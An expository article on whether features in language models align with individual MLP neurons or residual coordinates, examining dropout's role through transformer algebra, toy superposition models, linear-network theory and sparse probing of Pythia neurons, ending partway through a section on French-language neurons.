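# Neuron-basis alignment in language models trained without dropout

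## Neurons, residual coordinates and which models used dropout

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Nearly all large ones are transformers, which turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and revise that list through a stack of similar layers. People who want to explain how such a network arrives at its output often start with its individual units, called neurons. The properties of the text that the network represents, such as "this passage is in French" or "the previous token was a comma", are usually called features. Starting with neurons makes sense only if features fall on individual neurons more than on arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Features that do so are aligned with the neuron basis.

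One proposed cause of neuron-basis alignment is dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at every step. Roughly, the argument is that a unit has to be useful by itself if the units around it are often switched off. Developers of most recent large language models either set dropout to zero or report none, so these models can be used to test the argument. It is easy to misidentify which numbers inside the network count as neurons, and which numbers dropout acted on in the models that used it.

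### The parts of a transformer block

For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that item of the vocabulary. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks compute a vector from the current residual stream and add it back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into scores for the next token. A residual coordinate is one entry of this vector. GPT-2 medium, a model of about 400 million parameters,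 has 1,024 of them.

The MLP block is where the neurons are. For the GPT-2 and Pythia models that they study, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write it as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the residual stream after a normalization step. The matrix W_in maps x to a wider hidden layer, typically four times as wide as the stream, and b_in is a learned offset. The activation function σ then acts on each entry of the hidden layer separately. In these models σ is the GELU, which multiplies a number z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so that large positive numbers pass almost unchanged and large negative ones come out near zero. Finally W_out maps the hidden layer back to the width of the stream.

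An MLP neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer after σ and before W_out. Row j of W_in determines which inputs activate neuron j, and column j of W_out determines what neuron j adds to the residual stream when active. The neuron basis of a layer is the set of axes its MLP neurons define. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each of 24 layers, 98,304 in all.

Llama, Meta's family of openly released models, has a gated version of the block:

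MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

SiLU is a smooth function much like GELU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. An MLP neuron is now one entry of that product, so it has two rows of input weights instead of one. Its sign is also arbitrary, because reversing the signs of a row of W_up and the matching column of W_down doesn't change the block's output. A single neuron can take both large positive and large negative values, and these may occur on quite different text, so a description of a Llama neuron has to account for both.

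### What makes a basis privileged

A basis is privileged when the architecture or the training process treats its axes differently from those of a random rotation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses word embeddings as an example of a layer without a privileged basis. If an invertible matrix M is applied to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that come next, the model computes exactly what it did before, even though the coordinates have changed. There is therefore no reason to expect the original coordinates to be special.

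The same test fails on the hidden layer of an MLP block. Let a be the hidden layer before the activation function. If we rotate a by a matrix Q and undo the rotation in W_out, the block computes W_out Qᵀσ(Qa) instead of W_out σ(a). The two agree for every W_out only if σ(Qa) = Qσ(a), which is not true in general. For example, let σ be the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and let a = (1, −1). Applying the ReLU to a gives (1, 0). Rotating a by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1), which still has its negative entry. Reordering the neurons and undoing the reordering in W_out leaves the block's output unchanged, but mixing them generally does not. Without the activation function, the rotation would cancel out. *AERO* (2024), a paper on running language models on encrypted data, draws this contrast between ordinary MLP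 blocks and purely linear ones.

An elementwise activation function privileges the MLP neurons at any dropout rate, including 0. This also holds for the gated block, because multiplying two vectors entry by entry depends on the choice of axes, even without the SiLU.

Some experimental evidence supports giving the activation function this role. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) used activation functions whose special directions could be rotated away from the standard axes. The networks' representations aligned with those directions wherever they pointed. So in these networks the alignment came from the form of the activation function, not from which numbers are stored together in memory.

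Privilege is a much weaker property than alignment. In the toy-models paper, Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis only a minimal condition for asking whether neurons are interpretable, and show that features often don't align with the axes even when the basis is privileged. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues reported that they had expected the activation function to encourage alignment in transformers, but found most MLP neurons hard to interpret. Basis alignment therefore has to mean a measured tendency for features, large values or causal effects to fall on single axes more than on random directions.

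Unlike the neurons, the residual stream has no activation function acting on it. For any rotation R, we can replace the stream vector x with Rx if we also multiply every matrix that adds to the stream (the embedding, W_out, the attention output matrix) by R on the left and every matrix that takes input from the stream by Rᵀ on the right. Then (W_in Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_in x, so the hidden layers of all blocks do not change. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers that exploits this symmetry, makes explicit that the same R must appear everywhere. This is because all blocks add their outputs to one shared vector.

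Normalization, which rescales the stream before each block, is the one complication. RMSNorm, used in Llama, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which rotation does not change. LayerNorm, used in GPT-2 and Pythia, also subtracts the mean of the entries, and both versions usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Subtracting the mean and applying the gains depend on the axes, but this matters little. One can fold the gains into the next weight matrix, as Gurnee and colleagues do before analysing weights, and subtracting the mean removes only a single fixed direction.

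Experiments on real networks agree with the algebra. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a transformer with a normalization that has no preferred axes, rotated all its matrices as above and measured the loss again. The baseline loss was about 3.02 nats, and the changes were tiny, well below the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. A numerical check in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) found agreement to about fourteen decimal places. It also found that rotating the stream without adjusting the weights changes the function.

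Separately trained models do seem to use this freedom. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small model with 512 residual coordinates, each trained from a different random seed. The comparison relies on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few learned directions. An autoencoder fitted to one copy's residual stream does worse on another copy than guessing the average would. After a single fitted rotation, it recovers 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance. The fitted rotations also resemble uniformly random ones in their distance from the identity and in their eigenvalues. This is good evidence that the copies share no coordinate system, but weaker evidence that single coordinates within one copy are unremarkable, because reshuffling the axes would score about the same on both of those statistics. Some residual coordinates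 in trained transformers are in fact far from ordinary, which Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute to the Adam optimizer.

### The random-rotation control

The standard way to check whether a measured pattern depends on the neuron axes is to rotate the axes at random and repeat the measurement. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so any linear classifier that worked before has an equally good counterpart afterwards, and only the choice of axes differs. If single neurons predict a property no better than random directions do, the result does not depend on the neuron basis. If a feature does lie on one axis, the rotation spreads it across all of them. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a feature of size 1 would have a component of about 1/64 on each rotated axis.

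Elhage and colleagues applied the check to the residual stream by measuring kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the coordinates of one token's vector should look like draws from a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it was almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same vectors, so the extreme values were tied to the original axes. Elhage and colleagues note that a kurtosis of 3 does not rule out a privileged basis, because it can also arise in one if the features themselves have bell-shaped values.

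Gurnee and colleagues tested whether MLP neurons in one model have close counterparts in another. They correlated each neuron with every neuron in the other model, and then with random mixtures of the other model's neurons. They made the mixtures by multiplying each layer's activations by a matrix of Gaussian random numbers, which is approximately a rotation when the matrix is this large. Each layer yields as many mixtures as it has neurons, so neither comparison has more chances to produce a high correlation.

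The control is weaker for neurons than for the residual stream because an activation function affects the axes whether or not the network has learned anything. A ReLU layer with random weights has many entries at exactly zero and none below, and a rotation destroys that pattern. A simple statistic such as kurtosis or sparsity may therefore distinguish the neuron basis even in an untrained network. The experiments in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* avoided this problem by having no activation function just before the measured layer. One cannot do that in a language model, so a convincing test of neurons has to measure something an untrained layer would not show, such as a match with a recognizable concept, a counterpart in another training run, or a specific effect on the output.

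### Where dropout acts

Dropout at rate p sets each entry h_i of a vector h to zero with probability p and otherwise rescales it to h_i/(1 − p), which keeps its average value at h_i. The random choices are new each time, and dropout is turned off after training. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace the method to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who proposed it in 2012 with p = 0.5 to reduce co-adaptation, the tendency of units to work only in combination with particular other units. Rates in language processing fell over the following decade. Most large models now don't use dropout, because a single pass over the training data leaves little overfitting to prevent.

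The noise that dropout adds to entry i has variance p/(1 − p) times h_i² and is independent across entries. This noise is aligned with the coordinate axes, so rotating h before dropout changes the directions along which the noise falls. Dropout therefore privileges a basis too, but only the basis of the vector it acts on, which is why its placement matters.

In GPT-2-type models, dropout can act on the attention weights (the numbers that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one), on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks just before they join the residual stream, and sometimes on the embeddings. It does not act on the MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons in the GPT-2 replicas they studied and listed dropout among the possible reasons, but noted that in these models it applies to the output of the MLP layer and not to the activations inside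 it.

Let h be the vector of MLP neurons and D be dropout's random diagonal matrix of zeros and rescaling factors. During training, a GPT-2-style block adds D(W_out h + b_out) to the stream. At p = 0.1, this deletes about a hundred of GPT-2 medium's 1,024 output entries at each token, but every neuron still contributes to the other nine hundred or so. Dropout on the neurons themselves would give W_out Dh + b_out, which removes everything the dropped neurons contribute. It seems fair to treat these as different interventions. Dropout on block outputs, or sublayer-output dropout, singles out the residual coordinates and can affect the neuron basis only indirectly, by changing what the weights learn. Dropout on embeddings also acts on residual coordinates. Dropout on attention weights singles out neither basis, since it removes one token's contribution to another across all coordinates at once.

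In GPT-2, dropout zeroes entries of the vector that each block adds to the residual stream. The argument that dropout gives units their own meaning therefore applies to residual coordinates, whereas most work on interpretable neurons concerns the MLP hidden layer.

### Which models used dropout

The strongest evidence that a model was trained without dropout is its developer's own statement of the dropout rate. The research group EleutherAI has published this for two sets of models. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) gives the full training configuration of a 20-billion-parameter model, with attention dropout and hidden dropout both set to 0. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) does the same for a suite of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, built for research of this kind.

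It is less certain whether Llama was trained without dropout. Liu and colleagues observe that its developers do not report using dropout, which makes a rate of 0 likely but does not confirm it. Their observation is about the first Llama models, from 2023, so it is only suggestive for later ones such as Llama 3.1.

OPT, a suite of models from Meta, was trained with dropout. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) state in *OPT* that they used dropout of 0.1 "throughout", except on the embeddings. The suite is easily mistaken for a dropout-free one because it dates from the same period as GPT-NeoX-20B, and Biderman and colleagues list several OPT models as the equivalents of Pythia models in architecture and size. Results on OPT neurons should therefore be used as a comparison with results on models trained without dropout.

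| Model | Dropout in pretraining | Placement given with the rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | none given | Liu and colleagues, second-hand |
| GPT-2 replicas (small and medium) | 0.1 | MLP block output, not MLP neurons | Gurnee and colleagues |
| BERT | 0.1 | none given | Liu and colleagues, second-hand |
| OPT | 0.1 | "throughout", except on embeddings | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | rate 0 stated | attention and hidden dropout both 0 | Black and colleagues |
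| Pythia | rate 0 stated | attention and hidden dropout both 0 | Biderman and colleagues |
| Llama (2023) | none reported | none given | Liu and colleagues, second-hand |

BERT is an older Google model that fills in masked words instead of continuing a text. The table gives a dropout rate for OPT but doesn't list where dropout was applied, so it is unclear whether "throughout" includes the MLP neurons.

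The configuration file that comes with a downloaded model is weak evidence of whether the model was trained with dropout. The file for GPT-NeoX-20B on the model-sharing site Hugging Face at one time listed dropout on both attention and hidden layers. In *Set dropout in config.json to be 0 ?*, a user named hails pointed out that this contradicted the model's paper, wondered whether the values were a recommendation for fine-tuning, and proposed a correction, which the maintainers accepted. Dropout settings can also differ between pretraining and fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. Liu and colleagues used dropout for fine-tuning even in models they had pretrained without it, so "dropout-free" refers only to pretraining.

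### Three claims about dropout

The idea that dropout causes alignment can mean at least three things, and evidence that refutes one may leave the others untouched.

A single model trained without dropout whose features align with single units would refute the claim that dropout is necessary for such alignment. The model's developers would need to state a dropout rate of 0, and the alignment would need to exceed what random directions show. Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B can supply such a counterexample, and Llama can add further evidence, although its training is less well documented. Alignment comes in degrees, though, so dropout might still be necessary for strong alignment. Testing that would take an agreed threshold and a comparison between dropout rates.

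If dropout is sufficient for alignment, every model trained with dropout will be aligned, whatever the other training choices. A single counterexample would again refute this, in this case a dropout-trained model whose features are spread over many units. The claim can be tested only if it specifies where dropout is applied. GPT-2, for example, was trained with dropout on sublayer outputs but not on the neurons themselves. If its neurons turn out to respond to jumbles of unrelated things, that would count against the sufficiency of sublayer-output dropout for aligning neurons, but it would have no bearing on dropout applied directly to neurons.

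The weakest claim, and perhaps the most plausible, is that increasing dropout increases alignment, other things being equal. Finding aligned neurons in Pythia does not refute this, since the activation function could produce some alignment and dropout could add to it. Comparisons between released models cannot establish the claim either, because the models differ in too many other ways. The GPT-2 replicas and Pythia-160M had different training data, position encodings and numerical precision. OPT uses the ReLU where Pythia uses the GELU, and the activation function is the component that privileges the neuron basis. Testing the claim requires sets of training runs that vary only the dropout rate and its placement, with the same measure of alignment on each and enough random seeds to distinguish an effect from ordinary variation between runs. Liu and colleagues trained BERT and Pythia models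 at several dropout rates, which is the right kind of design, but they measured loss, task performance and how easily one can edit a stored fact, rather than alignment.

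## Toy models in which dropout aligns features with units

The rough argument is that training with dropout should align features with units by moving them off shared directions and onto units of their own. If a network stores a feature as a direction across many units, switching off any one of those units distorts that feature and every other feature that uses the unit. Dropout distorts a feature stored in a single unit only when it switches off that unit.

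This effect is best studied in a network where nothing else distinguishes a single unit from a mixture of units. In a language model's MLP, the activation function already privileges individual neurons, so the experiments below use a very small artificial network whose hidden layer has no activation function.

### The ReLU output model

Elhage and colleagues devised the ReLU output model to study superposition. It compresses n features into a hidden layer of m units, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

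h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the true feature values, h is the hidden layer and x' is the reconstruction. Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. The model reconstructs the features from h using the transpose of W and a learned offset b. In the synthetic training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error weighted by a number called its importance.

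If the features are dense (most are active at any time), the model gives the m most important ones perpendicular directions and does not represent the rest. As the features become sparser, the model starts to represent more of them than it has hidden units. The first arrangement to appear is the antipodal pair, in which one feature's direction is the exact negative of another's. This works because when only one of the two is active, the readout for the other is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The scheme fails only when both are active, which is rare for sparse features. With five very sparse features and two hidden units, the directions form a regular pentagon.

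The ReLU is applied to the output, which has one entry per feature, and not to h. The output therefore depends on W only through WᵀW. If O is a rotation, (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, so rotating the pentagon doesn't change the loss. With dropout on h, the product becomes WᵀDW, where D is the random diagonal matrix of zeros and rescaling factors. After a rotation it becomes WᵀOᵀDOW, which generally has a different distribution. Dropout thus privileges the basis of hidden units in a network that otherwise has no privileged basis. This algebra doesn't determine whether features will then move onto the axes or away from them.

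### Experiments with dropout on the hidden layer

Two people have tried adding dropout to toy models and posted their results on online forums. One of them gave all features the same importance, so that the orientation of the whole arrangement could be read from any feature the model represented. This person trained many models with two hidden units and recorded the direction of the longest feature vector W_i in each. Without dropout, these directions were spread evenly around the circle, as the model's rotational symmetry requires.

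When the features were sparse, with each active 20% of the time, dropout produced at least three regimes. Without dropout, the feature directions had no preferred orientation. At low dropout rates they avoided the hidden-unit axes, and above a rate of about 50% they clustered on them. Larger hidden layers also showed alignment at high rates. With dense features the effect disappeared or became much weaker, which the experimenter could not explain. A reader of the post added that the kurtosis of the hidden activations rises with the dropout rate, which also suggests that the axes become special.

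In *Superposition and Dropout* (2023), Edoardo Pona gave each feature less importance than the one before. The smallest models had five features and two hidden units. As sparsity increased, the models trained without dropout went from representing two features in perpendicular directions to representing all five in a pentagon. The models trained with dropout never got beyond antipodal pairs, which lay along the hidden-unit axes. Two axes can hold only two such pairs, so at least one of the five features was not represented.

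This is alignment in the sense that each feature falls on a single axis, but a unit can still have more than one meaning. A unit that carries an antipodal pair takes positive values for one feature and negative values for the other, so it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. *Incidental polysemanticity* describes the same outcome in a closely related model that replaces dropout with a penalty on the sum of absolute hidden activations. That penalty drives each feature onto one unit. Any two features have a 1/m chance of starting out most strongly tied to the same unit, and both can stay there if their signs differ. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that this can happen even when there are more than enough units for all the features.

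Pona also trained models with 20 features and five hidden units. Dropout reduced superposition when features were sparse. When they were dense, it slightly increased superposition, because the model weakly represented less important features that it would otherwise not have represented. The dropout rate was 0.4, which noticeably harmed reconstruction. A rate of 0.15 gave intermediate results for both superposition and performance. To check whether dropout was merely slowing training, Pona compared against a model trained without dropout and stopped once it reached the same performance. That model still had much more superposition.

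Together these experiments make a reasonable case that dropout can align features with units when the hidden layer has no activation function that could align them. However, the experiments are informal, and the evidence for alignment is mostly plots of directions. The effect also depends on the dropout rate and on sparsity, and at low rates the features avoid the axes, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

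### Surviving dropout and averaging it out

Pona's tentative explanation for the drop in superposition is that dropout is more likely to remove part of a feature when the feature uses more units. If dropout removes each unit with probability p, all k units of a feature remain with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1, this probability is 90% for a feature on one unit and 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% for a feature on five.

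This calculation treats every disturbance as equally bad, even though dropping one of a feature's five units removes a fifth of its strength but dropping its only unit erases it. Suppose a feature has value 1 and a direction of length 1, with equal weight 1/√k on each of k units. The model recovers the feature by taking the dot product of the masked hidden layer with that direction. The result is the average of k independent factors, each equal to 0 with probability p and to 1/(1 − p) otherwise. It has mean 1 and variance p/(k(1 − p)).

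| Units used by the feature | Chance that dropout removes none | Chance that dropout removes all | Variance of the feature's own readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 81% | 1% | 0.056 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.001% | 0.022 |
| 20 | 12% | practically 0 | 0.0056 |

*The values are for p = 0.1.*

Spreading a feature across many units makes small disturbances from dropout common but large ones very rare. Squared-error loss penalises large errors heavily, so dropout favours spreading if we consider only the feature's own readout.

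The stronger part of the survival argument concerns interference between features. Suppose two features share two units, with directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. These are perpendicular, so without dropout neither feature affects the other. Suppose also that the first feature has value 1 and the second is absent. At p = 0.1, dropout removes exactly one of the two units in 18% of cases. The first feature then reads 0.56, and the second reads 0.56 or −0.56 despite being absent. Dropout could not cause this false reading if each feature had its own unit.

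In the shared arrangement, the feature's own readout has a variance of 0.056 and the false reading adds another 0.056. The total of 0.11 equals the variance in the readout of a feature on a single unit. In a linear network with two equally important features, dropout therefore penalizes both arrangements equally.

The ReLU on the output breaks the tie in favour of sharing, at least in this small case. It removes the negative false readings, so with b = 0 the average squared error of the shared arrangement falls to 0.083. This may partly explain why features avoided the axes at low dropout rates, but it can't fully explain it, because the models in that experiment had more features than units. If every feature has an antipodal partner, the false reading that the ReLU removes for one feature appears as a positive reading for its partner, and the two arrangements tie again. None of this explains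 the alignment above 50%, and neither experimenter derives it.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat dropout in deeper networks as noise on a communication channel. A code without redundancy loses a fraction p of its information at every dropout layer, so (1 − p)^N remains after N layers, or 35% for p = 0.1 and ten layers. A redundant code can repair the damage at each layer and keep about 1 − p, or 90%, throughout. Moderate noise should therefore also lead deeper networks to spread their representations over many units, which discourages giving each unit its own feature.

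Marshall and Kirchner trained image autoencoders at several dropout rates to test whether dropout increases redundancy. Higher rates generally concentrated the variance of the hidden activations in fewer directions, which is a sign of redundancy. This result supports the claim, but it can't show how features lie relative to single units, because it is based on the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which don't change when the hidden layer is rotated.

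*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) has a similar limitation. It reports experiments on small MLPs trained on several parity problems at once, with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. A sparse autoencoder extracted features from the hidden layer, and an entropy-based measure counted them, giving less weight to those that were rarely or weakly active. Dropout reduced this count by up to half, with the largest reductions in narrow networks. The proposed explanation is that each feature takes up more units under dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. Reduced superposition need not mean alignment, since a network can hold fewer features and still spread each one across many units. The paper describes its dropout findings as preliminary.

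### An exact result for linear networks

For one type of network it is possible to work out exactly what dropout favours. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, analyse a network with one hidden layer of r units and no activation function. It computes UVᵀx and has to learn a linear map M. The incoming weights of hidden unit i form the vector v_i and its outgoing weights form u_i. The inputs are whitened, meaning that their entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Averaged over the random masks, the loss with dropout is the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

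λ Σ ‖u_i‖² ‖v_i‖², with λ = p/(1 − p)

Unit i adds the vector u_i(v_iᵀx) to the output, and the average squared length of that vector is ‖u_i‖²‖v_i‖². Dropout turns this contribution on and off, which adds noise in proportion to its squared length. Rotating the hidden layer leaves UVᵀ, and therefore the ordinary loss, unchanged, but it changes how the output is divided among the units. The dropout penalty depends on that division, so dropout privileges the basis of hidden units here as well.

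Suppose a network with two hidden units has to triple one input and pass on the other unchanged, so M = diag(3, 1). The obvious solution gives each input its own unit. With incoming and outgoing weights of equal length, the first unit has ‖u₁‖² = ‖v₁‖² = 3 and the second has ‖u₂‖² = ‖v₂‖² = 1. Leaving out the factor λ, the penalty is 9 + 1 = 10. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees splits each input's weight equally between the two units. All four squared lengths are then (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8.

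No other arrangement has a lower penalty. Mianjy and colleagues show that the penalty for a given map is at least λ/r times the square of the sum of its singular values. Here the singular values are 3 and 1, so the bound is 4²/2 = 8. At a general angle φ the penalty is 8 + 2cos²(2φ), so the axis-aligned solution has the highest penalty of any rotation. If both inputs mattered equally, with M = diag(1, 1), the penalty would be 2 at every angle, which agrees with the tie in the variance calculation above.

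Every optimal network is "equalized", meaning that ‖u_i‖‖v_i‖ is the same for all hidden units. In autoencoders that use the same weights to encode and decode, this also holds at every local optimum, however small the dropout rate. When Mianjy and colleagues trained linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, the differences in this product between units shrank towards zero, and did so faster at higher dropout rates.

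Dropout also changes what the network computes. In the example, the best network at p = 0.1 computes diag(2.8, 0.8) instead of diag(3, 1), since smaller weights reduce the penalty. At p = 0.5, the best network discards the weaker input and uses both units to carry the stronger one.

In linear networks, dropout thus privileges a basis without favouring one feature per unit. If features differ in size, it favours mixing them. This may be related to Pona's finding that, when features were dense and unequal in importance, dropout gave the less important ones a small share of the hidden layer. Pona saw this effect in linear models as well.

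A penalty on absolute activations, by contrast, favours the axes directly. For a direction of length 1, the penalty is 1 if the direction lies on an axis and √5 ≈ 2.24 if it is spread equally over five units. *An ETF view of Dropout regularization* (2018) also finds an evenly distributed code under dropout. For some autoencoders with a linear encoder, the optimum is an equiangular tight frame, a set of vectors that covers the space evenly, with the same angle between the lines through any two of them.

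### Units that share a direction

Most networks have activation functions, and dropout in their hidden layers can lead to duplicate units. In *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) derive a penalty much like the one for linear networks. The penalty is p/(2(1 − p)) times the sum over units of each unit's squared contribution to the output, averaged over the training data. They assume a squared-error loss, a single output and dropout after the last hidden layer.

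Zhang and Xu explain dropout's effect with two ReLU units that together have to produce a fixed output on two training examples. Dropout adds a penalty that grows with the sum of the units' squared contributions. Suppose the required outputs are 2 and 2. If the units specialize, with one contributing (2, 0) and the other (0, 2), the squared contributions sum to 4 + 4 = 8. If both units contribute (1, 1), the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. When part of one unit's contribution points away from the target, the other unit has to cancel it, and the penalty counts both parts. The penalty is therefore lowest when both units do the same thing, with input weights that point in the same direction, which Zhang and Xu call condensation.

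In several kinds of network, dropout made the units' input weights gather into a few shared directions, an effect called condensation. This happened in a network with 1,000 tanh units trained to fit a curve through a few points, whereas without dropout the directions stayed close to their random starting values. When the target was itself a network with one hidden unit and ten inputs, the units trained with dropout ended up with only two orientations. ResNet-18, an image classifier, also had fewer distinct weight directions when trained with dropout. Ordinary noise from training on tiny batches did not produce condensation, which suggests that dropout's particular kind of noise matters. The effect also depends on the data and does not occur with a single training example.

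Condensation makes it less clear what counts as alignment. Suppose that 50 units all respond to one feature and another 50 all respond to a second. Each unit responds to only one feature, while a random mixture of the 100 units responds to both, so the neuron basis is special. But each feature is spread across 50 units, so removing any one unit would have little effect on the output. A test that measures what each unit responds to would find strong alignment in this network, while a test that removes units one at a time might find almost none. The directions that condensed units share also need not match features a person would recognize, and Zhang and Xu did not test whether they do.

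### What carries over to transformers

The hidden layer of the ReLU output model is more like the residual stream than like an MLP layer, because one linear map writes to it and another reads from it, with no activation function in between. Sublayer-output dropout also acts on vectors just before they are added to the residual stream, so the argument from the toy model applies most directly to residual coordinates.

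The toy model only loosely matches even transformers trained with dropout. In the toy model, the dropout mask applies to the entire hidden layer, while in a transformer each mask applies only to one block's output. A feature that an early block has written therefore survives when dropout zeroes some entries of a later block's output, and later blocks can also write the same feature again. A reader of Pona's post suggested that dropout might reduce superposition within a layer while encouraging redundancy between layers. Pona expects the effect in multilayer transformers to be more complex than in the toy model.

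If alignment with residual coordinates required dropout on sublayer outputs, a model trained without it should show no more structure on single coordinates than on random directions. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute such structure to the Adam optimizer, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate at any dropout rate. Their explanation predicts that the structure will also appear in models trained without dropout, and finding it there would be evidence that dropout isn't necessary.

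Another difficulty is that the usual dropout rate is low. GPT-2 and OPT used 0.1, whereas the toy models with equally important features aligned only above about 0.5 and avoided the axes at low rates. If real models behaved the same way, dropout would spread their features across residual coordinates. The exact threshold is unreliable because it probably depends on the number of features and their importance, and Pona's models were aligned at 0.4. Still, the toy results give no good reason to expect alignment at 0.1.

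The toy hidden layer has no activation function, so the toy results give very little basis for predicting how sublayer-output dropout affects MLP neurons. Interpretable neurons in a model trained without dropout would be consistent with all of these results.

Whether duplicate neurons are a sign of dropout also depends on where the dropout is applied. If it acted on the neurons, copies would protect a feature against the loss of any one neuron, and the work on condensation suggests that training would produce them. Dropout on a sublayer's output gives copies within a layer no such advantage, because two neurons that each write the same vector at half strength lose exactly the same entries as one neuron that writes it at full strength. Copies in different layers would help, since each block has its own random mask. Sublayer-output dropout therefore doesn't easily explain the near-duplicate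 neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 replicas, unless the copies are in different layers.

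## Sparse probing of neurons in Pythia

The toy models leave open whether features align with single MLP neurons in a real language model trained without dropout. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 features in ten groups, including the language of a text, programming languages, parts of speech, capitalization, compound words such as "social security", and facts about people, such as occupation.

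They used the first release of Pythia. EleutherAI later retrained the suite, and the published configuration with dropout 0 belongs to the retrained version. Biderman and colleagues list the changes between the two versions (batch sizes, the learning-rate schedule, the attention software and the number of saved checkpoints). Dropout is not among them, so the first release very probably had none either.

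### How a sparse probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's internal activations. An ordinary linear probe can use every neuron in a layer, so it may succeed even if the feature is a mixture of thousands of them. A k-sparse probe can use only k neurons. Building one takes four steps:

1. Label a set of texts. For French, Gurnee and colleagues took excerpts from European Parliament proceedings in nine languages and marked each one as French or not French.
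2. Run the model on the texts and record the MLP neurons of one layer. If the feature belongs to a single token, record the activations at that token. If it belongs to a whole excerpt, as a language does, average each neuron over the excerpt.
3. Choose k neurons.
4. Fit a linear classifier to those k neurons alone and score it on new texts.

Gurnee and colleagues did this for every layer and lowered k from 256 to 1. If the score stays high as k falls, a few neurons are enough to predict the feature. At k = 1, the classifier is a threshold on one neuron's activation.

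The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive examples it identifies). A classifier that labels every example positive scores 0.33 when a fifth of the examples are positive, as in the compound-word data.

Choosing the neurons is the hard part of sparse probing, because the 2,048 neurons in one layer of Pythia-70M already allow about 1.4 billion sets of three. The simplest method ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the feature, and takes the top k. Another fits a probe to many neurons with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then keeps the neurons with the largest weights. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set and can prove that it has found it, but Gurnee and colleagues had to limit the search to 50 preselected neurons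 and one minute, and it often ran out of time. To sweep from 256 neurons down to one, they repeatedly fitted a probe and discarded the neurons with the smallest weights.

| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Largest difference in mean activation | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Largest weights in a penalized probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
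| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

*Average F1 on new data across models and features, using the best layer for each.*

The selection rule makes little difference, and one well-chosen neuron does nearly as well as eight. Random neurons also carry useful information. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which uses MLP neurons to detect factual errors in a model's answers, reports a similar pattern. On trivia questions, selected neurons beat the average of 250 random sets from the same layers, most clearly when the sets were very small. But a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal. So a layer can hold information about a feature in many neurons even when one stands out.

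### Neurons for French and German

The clearest single-neuron results concern what Gurnee and colleagues call context features, which apply to most of the tokens in a passage. One neuron in Pythia-70M separates French from eight other languages. The probe used activations averaged over whole excerpts, so a neuron that responded only to French nouns might also have separated them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore checked the neuron's activation on every token and found it active on French text in general and on little else.

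They then fixed the neuron at 0 for every token and measured the model's loss again. Loss on French text rose by 8% on average, a large effect for one of 12,288 neurons, while loss on other languages barely changed.

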